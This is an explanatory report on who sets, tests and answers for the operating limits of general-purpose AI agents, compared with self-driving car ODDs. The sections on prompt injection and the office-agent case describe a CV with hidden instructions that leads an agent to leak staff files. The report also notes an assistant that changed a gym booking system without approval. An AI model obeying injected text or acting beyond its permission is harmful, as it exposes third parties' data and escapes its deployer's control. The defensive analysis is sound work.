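# Who decides which operating conditions a general-purpose AI agent must be expected to handle

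## What are an AI agent's operating conditions, and what has to be decided about them?

Whether a product is safe depends on the conditions in which people use it. Engineers rate a lift for a stated load, and a court hearing a claim about a collapsed ladder will ask what uses the manufacturer could have expected, which is mostly clear from the ladder's purpose. A general-purpose AI agent is software that plans and carries out many kinds of task by operating other software, so its expected uses can't be inferred from a single purpose. Someone has to decide which tasks, documents, permissions and misuses the agent must handle, and engineers, companies and lawmakers have not agreed on who should decide.

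### General-purpose agents and single-domain agents

An agent is built around a large language model, the kind of system that runs a chatbot. The builder connects the model to tools, functions that fetch information (read an email) or change something (make a bank transfer). *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling agents, describes how the parts work together. The user types a request. A control program called the harness passes the model the request and a record of every tool call so far, with its result. The model outputs the next tool call, the harness runs it and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete. So nobody writes out the steps beforehand, and each step depends partly on the text the last tool returned.

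People disagree about what separates an agent from a chatbot. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of an agent. OpenAI emphasizes finishing tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over its own process and use of tools. EU law has no definition either, as the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* acknowledges. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, offers a workable test. To be included, an agent had to make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level request, be able to change things on a computer, and adapt to new tasks from incomplete instructions.

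For operating conditions, the more important distinction is between single-domain and general-purpose agents. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) uses an airline booking agent as an example of a single-domain agent. It can look up tickets and issue refunds but has no access to the open internet, so an engineer can write a rule such as "never cancel a flight once the passenger has flown part of it", and ordinary software can enforce it. A complete list of such rules is much harder to write for ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and OpenClaw, which have broad tools and an open-ended set of tasks. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard test sets) for agent safety and security. Five of the 25 benchmarks for single-domain agents stated checkable rules for the agent as a whole, and none of the 55 for general-purpose agents did. A narrow domain therefore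 makes a complete list feasible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will write one.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) points out that generality comes in degrees. An agent's sales description is a poor guide to how general it is. Staufer and colleagues classified agents by what they can do in practice, so they counted Claude Code as general-purpose. Anthropic advertises it for coding, but it can do many other things by writing code. Other builders use broad descriptions. The makers of Muse, an assistant listed in *Sapien*, offer it for "everyday tasks to personal goals".

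### Kinds of operating condition

An agent's operating conditions are everything it meets in use that can change how it behaves. The fullest official guidance on them is probably the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), for organisations that want to use agents. Most of the examples below follow it.

| Condition | An easier case | A harder case |
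| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Summarise an internal meeting | Carry out a financial transaction |
| User | One employee who knows the agent's limits | Several people with different access rights, all using the same agent |
| Input | A knowledge base that trusted colleagues maintain | Web pages and attachments from strangers, some of them hostile |
| Tools and permissions | Read one database | Change records, send email, use a browser without restriction |
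| State of the data | The current company policy | An outdated policy that nobody removed |
| Other agents | None | Another agent passes on an invented stock figure, and this one orders goods on the strength of it |
| Length of run | One lookup | Dozens of steps, with no human check between them |

Users belong in the table because their misunderstandings affect the outcome. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants did not understand when they should take over from the agent. Length of run is included because an agent has to keep its memory, context and aim consistent from one step to the next, which Lassiter and Bent call temporal coherence. A mistake early in a long run can spoil every step after it.

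Risk also depends on how the conditions combine. Hostile text can at worst cause a bad summary if the agent can only read, but it may cause a data leak if the agent can also send email. IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and lists access to external systems as a factor in both. Such access exposes the agent to more attacks and lets a successful attack do more damage. Separate lists of safe tasks and safe tools would not account for these combinations.

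The deployer, the organisation that uses the agent, chooses some of these conditions by picking the tasks, connecting the tools and granting the permissions. It doesn't choose others, such as a malicious attachment or a stale record. The difference matters when someone writes an operating envelope, a stated set of conditions within which the agent is meant to work safely. Engineers of automated vehicles call their version the operational design domain. A deployer can keep an agent out of the payment system by not connecting the two, but it can't keep out hostile emails this way, because some person or program has to read an email to find out that it is hostile.

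### Prompt injection

The hostile input that most worries security specialists is prompt injection, which is text in a web page, message or file that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, technical director David C explains why it is so hard to stop. He compares it with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into an ordinary web form. Programmers can prevent that attack completely because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model predicts what comes next from a single stretch of text, with no such separation between the builder's instructions and a stranger's document.

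David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. Builders can make an attack less likely to work by training a model to favour its proper instructions or by marking outside material as data. He recommends designing on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, and he measures the possible damage by what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

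His main illustration is a CV with hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Applicants do try this. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 CVs collected by the recruitment-software company hireEZ and found hidden injected text (for instance, white letters on a white page or one-point type) in about 1% of them. More than 90% of those injections only added data, such as extra skills or made-up experience, and gave the model no instructions. So roughly one CV in a thousand, or fewer, contained instructions. A firm that receives a thousand applications a year might expect about one, though the estimate depends on how many the detectors missed.

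### The parties

At least five parties have a part in what an agent does:

- The developer trains the underlying model.
- The agent builder joins the model to tools, instructions and memory, and offers the result as an agent.
- The deployer uses the agent under its own authority.
- The user gives it requests, often as an employee or customer of the deployer.
- Affected outsiders never chose to deal with the agent at all.

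An incident in Australia shows that an AI agent can affect people who have no contract with anyone who made or ran it. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user altered the booking system without approval and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the change.

Companies that supply individual tools and connections are often a sixth party, and both IMDA and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, include them. Terms vary between documents. The Forum's "developers" include firms that build agents as well as firms that train models, and the EU AI Act uses "provider", which has its own legal tests.

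One firm may hold several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, builds the agent, and hosts the virtual computer on which it runs. HubSpot, which sells business software, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models. Its customers then fill in templates, choose what triggers the agent, and decide which actions need approval, so they are deployers who also do a little of the agent builder's work. Staufer and colleagues call the resulting agent a "joint product" of the platform and the business customer. The platform cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use the agent, and the customer cannot inspect how the model behaves.

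### The office-agent case

In a hypothetical case, a firm of 40 people buys an agent that its builder sells "for any office task". Another company trained the model inside the agent. The firm connects the agent to its email, staff files and payment system. A manager then asks the agent to shortlist job applicants. One CV contains instructions that the manager cannot see, and the agent follows them and emails the staff files to a stranger.

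The theft goes beyond what Zhang and colleagues describe, since the applicants in their study wanted a better ranking. It is still plausible, because Staufer and colleagues report that in 2025 security researchers found a way to extract data from services connected to Comet, a browser agent made by Perplexity.

To shortlist applicants, the agent needed the CVs but not the staff files or the payment system, though the payment system played no part in the leak. IMDA advises giving an agent only the minimum tools and data that its task requires. This is sensible but hard to apply here, because the minimum depends on the task and the firm bought the agent for all of its tasks. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that would have helped: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A job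 applicant has no right to open staff files, so an agent reading an applicant's CV should not be able to open them either. Someone would still have had to build that restriction into the product, or the firm would have had to know to ask for it.

The choice of task also had legal consequences. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) classify CV screening as a high-risk use under the AI Act, which brings strict requirements. They argue that an agent's regulatory position depends on its domain, its external actions and whose rights those actions affect, and hardly at all on its internal design. By that reasoning, the firm changed its agent's legal position when it asked the agent to screen CVs.

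### Three decisions

Debate about cases like this tends to focus on who is "responsible". The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility. The AI Agent Index website warns that no single entity bears clear responsibility, and IMDA holds that organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for what the agents do. Each of these statements could be about any of three decisions, and the responsible party may differ from one decision to another.

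One decision is who defines the conditions that the agent must handle. In the office case, the builder's phrase "for any office task" covers shortlisting but leaves open whether the agent should withstand a hostile CV. The firm also defined some of the conditions, perhaps without realising it, when it connected the staff files. Public bodies can help define them too. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, advises organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks, which amounts to a rough operating envelope, although the advice isn't binding. The same decision includes how many steps an agent may take without approval, and Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* stresses that it matters whether the developer, the deployer or the end user sets that number.

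Another decision is who tests the agent in those conditions. Testing the model alone is not enough because, as the AI Agent Index notes, the results depend on the tools and level of autonomy added later. In the office case, the developer had the model but had never seen the firm's mix of email, staff files and payments. The firm had that mix, but its 40 employees were presumably busy with other work. Whoever writes the list of conditions could leave the testing to someone else, such as an independent laboratory working from a regulator's list.

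The last thing to decide is who pays when the agent fails. This decision has a default, because whoever suffers a loss bears it until a law or contract shifts it to someone else. Here the loss first falls on the employees whose files the stranger now has, though they had no part in defining the conditions or testing the agent. The applicant who wrote the hidden text is the obvious wrongdoer but may be impossible to find or unable to pay. The payer also need not be at fault, since an insurer can cover a failure it did not cause.

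The decisions do affect one another. If a builder had to pay only for failures under the conditions it had stated, it could reduce its liability by stating very few, while still selling an agent that can do almost anything. If it had to pay for every failure, it would have a reason to test widely or remove some of the agent's permissions, and its customers would face higher prices or a less useful agent.

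## How are operating limits set for self-driving cars, and who answers when a car leaves them?

Car engineers had to specify operating limits before agent builders did. They call these limits the operational design domain (ODD). J3016, a document from the engineering society SAE International, defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include weather, geography, time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. ASAM's *OpenODD*, a draft computer language for writing ODDs, reproduces the whole definition.

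An ODD therefore describes the conditions a car is designed for, not the roads where people will actually use it. It doesn't stop them from using the car outside those conditions. ASAM, an association of car makers and their suppliers, says that confusing the ODD with the real world is a known misuse of the term.

J3016 also defines the levels of driving automation, which determine who has to act when conditions change. At Level 2, the system steers and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road the whole time. A Level 3 system does the driving but may prompt a human to take over. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human to take over while it is within its ODD. A Level 5 system would have an unlimited ODD, but nobody sells a car with one.

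### Writing an ODD

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually cited as ISO 34503, gives developers a common structure that sorts operating conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic elements. Scenery is whatever stays in place, such as lanes, road surfaces, junctions and traffic lights. Environment covers weather, dust, smoke, light and wireless connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed. The developer then includes each attribute, excludes it, or allows it on a condition.

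ISO's 2022 transport vocabulary, in its entry for *operational design domain*, gives the example of a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic, in fair weather and on well-kept roads. An invented ODD for a feature of that kind might look like this:

| | Include | Exclude | Allow on a condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenery | Motorways with a central barrier and visible lane markings | Roadworks, toll plazas, any road with traffic lights | Tunnels, if the tunnel lighting works |
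| Environment | Daylight, dry road, air above 3 °C | Snow, ice, visibility below 200 m | Rain up to 2.5 mm an hour, if the car stays below 40 km/h |
| Dynamic elements | Cars, lorries and motorcycles; own speed up to 60 km/h | Pedestrians or cyclists on the carriageway | Own speed up to 80 km/h, if there is a vehicle ahead to follow |

The limits include numbers because engineers have to test the boundary. If a limit were just "light rain", two engineers could disagree about whether a test run fell inside the operational design domain (ODD).

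The table has no entry for a flooded lane or a loose horse, so whether the ODD covers them depends on the default the developer chose. A restrictive ODD covers only the conditions the developer has included. A permissive one covers everything the developer hasn't excluded, as does selling an agent "for any office task". The choice matters because, as ASAM accepts, no list of attributes is ever complete. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*, give a long list that includes road friction, the age of the map data, the reliability of communications, and temporary traffic rules during a hurricane evacuation. They also want developers to state which rare events are in scope, such as a police traffic stop. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, warns that a very detailed ODD can become too large to work with, and suggests starting with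 a coarse one and adding detail only where it changes how the vehicle behaves.

ISO has a separate term, the target operational domain, for the real conditions where the car will drive. Before deployment, the developer is supposed to compare the ODD with what other parties need there. Those parties can also write an ODD themselves. For instance, a city council buying a shuttle service could put one in its purchasing specification and ask manufacturers to meet it.

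### Leaving the ODD

Hawkins wants evidence that a car with an ODD drives safely inside the stated conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then hands control to a human or reaches a safe state.

A car can detect some limits more easily than others. It can measure its own speed and look up its road on a map, but heavy rain is harder because it may blind the camera that has to detect it. When a Level 3 car detects that it has reached a limit, it asks the person in the driver's seat to take over. A Level 4 car may have nobody in that seat, so it has to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre and end in a minimal risk condition, which usually means a safe stop.

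How safe the stop must be is not fully settled. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on J3016, has pushed for four years to set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. In his view, a car is arguably Level 3, not Level 4, if it waits for remote help by pausing in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not (Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*).

ISO also calls for tests outside the ODD, to make sure people can't misuse the system in situations it wasn't built for. A manufacturer that tests only inside its declared limits doesn't learn what the car does when somebody ignores those limits.

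### Known and unknown scenarios

An ODD lists conditions, but a crash usually needs a particular sequence of events within those conditions. Another standard, ISO 21448, deals with these sequences. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when no component has broken and the system is simply not good enough for the situation, or a person misunderstands it. It sorts scenarios in two ways at once:

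| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Confirm by testing | Redesign the system or narrow its ODD until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Unknown | Harmless, but nobody has checked | Search for these by simulation and road driving, and move them into the known row |

The aim is to reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous scenarios. Developers can't prove that no unknown ones remain, so their argument for release is always that they have searched enough and found few enough new hazards.

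ISO 21448 counts reasonably foreseeable misuse among the causes of hazardous events, so the analysis covers drivers who trust the system too much or misread what mode it is in. It excludes deliberate alteration of the system, which the standard treats as abuse. Misuse and abuse can be hard to tell apart. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, some Tesla owners wedged an orange or a water bottle into the steering wheel so that the car would register a hand. This is deliberate, but it is also foreseeable once owners are sharing tips about it.

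### Who declares the limits and who approves them

In most places the manufacturer proposes the ODD and a public authority accepts it, restricts it or refuses it. California publishes the most detailed version of this arrangement, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in 2026. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer that wants a permit has to:

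- identify the ODD and certify that the design makes the car incapable of driving itself outside it;
- list common or restricted conditions, such as bad weather, that the car can't handle reliably, and describe how it reacts to them;
- test the car for at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads throughout the intended ODD (heavy trucks need far more);
- submit a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough;
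- show that it can pay court judgments, through insurance, a bond or its own funds.

The California DMV may consult outside experts on the safety case, and it issues the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. A manufacturer that wants to expand into new areas must apply again and wait for approval. The DMV can also narrow an ODD. Its April 2026 announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, lists powers to limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive.

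The manufacturer defines the operating limits and does most of the testing, while the state checks the work and can reject it. The US federal government does less beforehand. Manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal vehicle standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) intervenes later through investigations and recalls.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, resembles the Californian model. The manufacturer describes the operational design domain (ODD), and the approval authority has the vehicle assessed against it. Under UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, governments set some of the limits themselves. The driver can activate the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation capped speed at 60 km/h at first, and governments later raised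 the cap to 130 km/h.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the clearest law on who answers for the driving. The minister authorises a vehicle for particular locations and circumstances, and a named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the vehicle drives there. While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet had to decide what happens at the edge of an authorised area.

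### Tesla's Autopilot on the wrong road

California requires cars at Level 3 and above to be incapable of driving themselves outside their ODD. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the rule doesn't cover it. Tesla's instructions told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided, limited-access highways without stop signs or crossing traffic, but for years drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

In April 2019 George McGee did so on a two-lane county road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while his foot was on the accelerator. The car was doing 62 miles per hour where the limit was 45. It ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

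The crash was one of many. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, the summary of an investigation that covered about 2.03 million cars, counts 467 crashes and 14 deaths. NHTSA was concerned that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings and extra checks on drivers. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had kept crashing, and owners had to opt into part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

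Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to a jury on two theories of defective design: that drivers could activate Autopilot on roads it wasn't built for, and that it did too little to make sure they were paying attention. The evidence on attention included "strikeouts," which the car imposed when a driver ignored repeated warnings. A strikeout disabled Autopilot, but only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. Marquette University Law School reports that McGee collected 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash.

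The warnings in the owner's manual did not get the case against Tesla dismissed either. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Bloom allowed a failure-to-warn claim partly because Autopilot's risks might be hard to extract from a manual on the car's touchscreen. McGee admitted that he hadn't been driving safely, but testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. The judge declined to treat him as automatically the only person responsible.

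In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), Tesla owed more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. If McGee himself had been injured, his 67% share of the fault would have barred him from recovering anything in most US states. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers.

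Bloom refused in February 2026 to set the verdict aside, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

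The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade groups, makes the fullest case for Tesla. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had geofencing (software that blocks a feature outside approved areas), a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber replies that none of these was industry custom in 2019, that ordinary buyers wouldn't have expected them, and that no car available then could have saved the victims from a driver who was overriding the system with his foot. It adds that punishing a company for leaving out further safety features will discourage companies from introducing any.

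Some of these arguments are persuasive. More sensitive braking produces false alarms, and a car that brakes for no reason can cause a crash behind it. The accelerator is also a real problem for the plaintiffs, since nobody can be sure that McGee would have watched the road if Autopilot had refused to start. But false alarms are irrelevant to geofencing. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a Cadillac whose Super Cruise feature worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver's eyes. This shows that a company could build the limit into the car at the time, though one expensive model doesn't establish an industry custom.

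Whatever the appeals court decides about the money, the facts show that a declared limit does little when drivers can easily exceed it. Tesla had defined something like an ODD and described it accurately in the manual, yet McGee's car still allowed Autopilot on a road with a stop sign. Tesla's marketing also undercut the limit. The company told viewers in a 2016 video that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A later section covers how far product law in general expects manufacturers to guard against this kind of use.

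### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis were operating where the state had approved them, so locking them inside their approved area wouldn't have helped.

Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, and on 20 December they crossed more than 7,000, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, then waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. That day, so many cars sent requests that the remote staff fell behind, and some cars sat at the junctions.

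Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it by hand. Waymo notes that the total includes ordinary traffic delays, so it overstates the number of stalls at dark traffic lights. Requests began to far exceed normal levels at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

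San Francisco's agencies saw more trouble than that timeline suggests. The first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move the car so that other units could get in. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes this and two other cases in which Waymo cars got in the fire department's way. In one, a stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It concedes that its records weren't designed to measure this and that it can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

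The scale was new, but most elements of what Waymo called a "novel challenge" were familiar. Smith calls the road conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable", and San Francisco, which has been planning for a major earthquake for years, says the same of power cuts in general. There had also been warnings about the cars. Fortune (2025) reports that city transport and fire officials flagged dozens of robotaxi standstills in the months before the state approved Waymo's paid driverless service in 2023. In June 2025 dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to the same hotline without getting effective help, until the mayor texted Waymo.

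In ISO 21448's terms, a dark traffic light was a known scenario and apparently not hazardous for a single car. It became hazardous when hundreds of cars encountered dark lights at the same time and depended on the same group of remote workers. An ODD doesn't capture this well because ISO 34503's categories describe the surroundings of a single vehicle. A manufacturer could list "traffic lights not working" as included, test it thoroughly with one car, and still learn nothing about the queue for remote workers. Smith suspects that this is a general weakness in the industry, and noticed that some of the stuck robotaxis were blocking others.

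Waymo has since added an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark a whole district as blacked out so that Waymo cars need fewer confirmations. The company told the Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its current rulemaking. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that city supervisors who questioned the company in March 2026 were not convinced that its promises were enough.

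The DMV's new rules cover part of the problem. Since July 2026, a manufacturer of driverless cars has had to certify that its staff answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and that it will direct its fleet away from an area within two minutes of an official's message. The call requirement would have helped the dispatcher on hold a great deal, but a car already stuck at a junction may be unable to leave when directed. San Francisco had also asked for emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, which companies would have to test in joint exercises with local agencies.

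Local governments have little power to insist on this. When Waymo applied to carry passengers in more of California, San Diego's transit agency objected, citing the San Francisco power cut and asking for a local say in where the cars operate. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff asked Waymo for more detail on how it protects riders during disruptions, but ruled that the agency's objections were outside the scope of the review, noted that road safety was the DMV's responsibility, and approved the expansion in August. The DMV had approved the larger ODD on 21 November 2025, a month before the power cut. Manufacturers must give local authorities written notice of an ODD, but the authorities can't veto it, and their firefighters and dispatchers have to deal with the stalled cars. Smith calls this work an effective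 subsidy to the companies.

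## Can the operating limits of a general-purpose agent be written down and tested?

An operational design domain (ODD) for a self-driving car only has to cover driving. An agent sold "for any office task" has no single activity, so it isn't obvious where a list of its operating conditions should begin. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed defining these conditions for one use at a time. The security firm Trail of Bits published the paper in March 2023, before agents were common, and it appeared as a preprint in June 2026.

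### Khlaaf's proposal

Khlaaf writes that most AI audits examine a system's general properties without specifying where people will use it. She argues that without a specified use, the risks of a general model are "intractable" to assess because it has too many applications. For example, an invented fact does little harm in a short story but could kill someone in a dosage instruction. She wants developers to define an operational design domain (ODD) for AI systems too, and to assess the risks of each intended use separately. Separate assessments are needed because even when two uses share a risk, its causes and consequences may differ.

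She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no standard procedure for a "generic" vehicle. So engineers needn't wait until somebody can evaluate a general model on every conceivable task. The comparison is weaker after approval. An airline can't convert a passenger jet to an entirely different purpose, but the manager in the office case turned a general assistant into a recruitment tool by typing one sentence. Assessing each use separately only helps if something stops people from putting the agent to uses that nobody has assessed.

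Khlaaf sorts the conditions into five categories, shown here with entries for the office case:

| Category | What it covers | In the office case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | The field of use, such as health, law or finance | Recruitment |
| Users | People who use, build or check the system, and people whose data it handles | The manager, the applicants, the staff |
| Vector | The part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads, such as data, model or interface | The text of a CV |
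| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, race, sex and others | An applicant's age, inferred from a graduation date |
| Assets | Data, money, equipment and other things the organisation must protect | The staff files |

The "users" category lists nine roles for a human in the loop, including "warm body". Khlaaf wants assessors to specify which role the human has, because a vague promise of human oversight can hide risks.

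Assessors then work through the categories and record each hazard that their combinations suggest. One of her sample entries concerns software that classifies skin cancers. The hazard comes from training data that doesn't properly represent some groups, the trigger is using the software on non-white skin, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. She fills in the five categories as "human health", "end user", "training data", "race" and "data". She rates the hazard 2B, where 2 means "critical" on a severity scale from 1 (worst) to 4, and B means "probable" on a frequency scale from A (most frequent) to E. The developer adds a safeguard, recalculates the rating, and repeats this until no undesirable risk is left.

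The frequency letter is the weak part, because Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood outside the paper's scope and calls it an open problem for AI. Her other sample hazards are a numerical error in a self-driving car and the distress of workers who label hateful text, neither of which involves an agent that chooses its own steps. The taxonomy also has no category for an agent's permissions or how long it runs, though she invites others to add categories.

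### A sample envelope for the office agent

Her method would produce an operating envelope for shortlisting applicants, not for the office agent as a whole. In the hypothetical envelope below, a line is enforceable if ordinary software outside the model can check it and stop the agent.

| Line of the envelope | Enforceable? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the hiring manager can start the task | Yes | Software checks who has signed in |
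| The agent reads only the CVs in one vacancy's folder | Yes | The file tool refuses everything else, including staff files |
| The agent can't reach the payment system or the web | Yes | The firm doesn't connect them |
| The agent emails only the hiring manager | Yes | The email tool rejects other addresses |
| A run ends after 200 CVs or 500 tool calls | Yes | A counter stops it |
| The manager approves every rejection | Partly | Software can require a click but can't make the manager read the CV |
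| The ranking follows the written job criteria | No | Whether it does is a matter of judgement |
| The ranking doesn't depend on age, sex, race or disability | No | Software can delete a birth date but not every clue to age |
| The agent doesn't invent qualifications | No | Another model could check, but it could also be wrong |
| The agent never follows instructions in a CV | No | The model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data |

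Under this envelope, the hostile CV can't cause the leak even if the model follows every instruction in it, because the agent can't open the staff files or email a stranger. The CV could still move its author to the top of the shortlist, or make the agent write something false about another applicant.

Hong and colleagues sorted rules in a similar way for three single-domain agents: an airline assistant, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. Software could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74%), 88 of them with only simple checks. The share was lowest for medical records, where the researchers had language models write the rules because the benchmark had none. The rules that software couldn't enforce were about tone, invented facts, the order of steps and common sense.

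Engineers can sometimes make a rule enforceable by rewriting it, but the new version may block reasonable requests. Hong and colleagues consider a rule that an airline agent shouldn't offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A stricter version would block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Software can check that easily, but a customer who asks for "something for my trouble" would get no compensation.

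### Too many combinations to test

An engineer who wants to test the office agent more broadly might describe each run by six attributes: the task, the user, the kind of input, the data the agent can read, the ways it can send information out, and the length of the run. If each attribute has ten values, there are 1,000,000 combinations.

A large company could probably afford to test each of a million combinations once. Hong and colleagues paid about $80 for each run of a benchmark with 50 to 300 tasks, so at that rate a million tasks would cost between about $270,000 and $1.6 million. But one attempt per combination isn't enough, because a language model can behave differently when it repeats the same task. Adding four more attributes would also raise the number of combinations to ten billion.

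Software testers often reduce the number of runs by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. Six attributes with ten values each form 15 pairs of attributes, and each of these has 100 pairs of values, which makes 1,500 in total. One run covers 15 of them, so the tester needs at least 100 runs. That is far fewer than testing every combination would take, but these runs may miss a failure that depends on a particular combination of three values. There are 20,000 possible triples of values and each run covers 20, so 100 runs cover at most a tenth of them.

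The leak in the office case needs three attributes: a CV with hostile instructions, access to the staff files, and a way to email strangers. With only two of these, the files would stay inside the firm, so a tester could cover every pair and never see the leak. Covering every triple takes at least 1,000 runs, and covering every set of four takes at least 10,000.

*STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, also found full coverage infeasible because the combinations grow too fast. One of its baselines was a method that covers four-way interactions. Even complete coverage of the values in the engineer's list would leave cases untested, because a single value such as "a CV with hostile instructions" can be worded in any number of ways, and an agent may resist one wording and obey another.

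Existing safety tests leave large gaps too. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) generated unsafe tool calls to see how many would get past rules derived from existing benchmarks. In an email environment, 56.4% got past them when the underlying model was GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. According to the paper, complete coverage is unattainable in practice, although larger test budgets increase coverage.

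### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the agent completes 3,000 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is therefore about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million runs. A single failure among the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million runs would require about three million runs without a failure.

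*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why industries with dangerous products don't rely on testing alone. A commercial aircraft should have a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion hours, and showing this by testing would take around 115,000 years of operation. Aircraft makers need far less testing because they understand the design. If engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without a failure support a prediction of another 10n, but without that confidence there is only about an even chance of another n. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible for machine learning, so an agent's developer can't use this argument to justify testing the model less.

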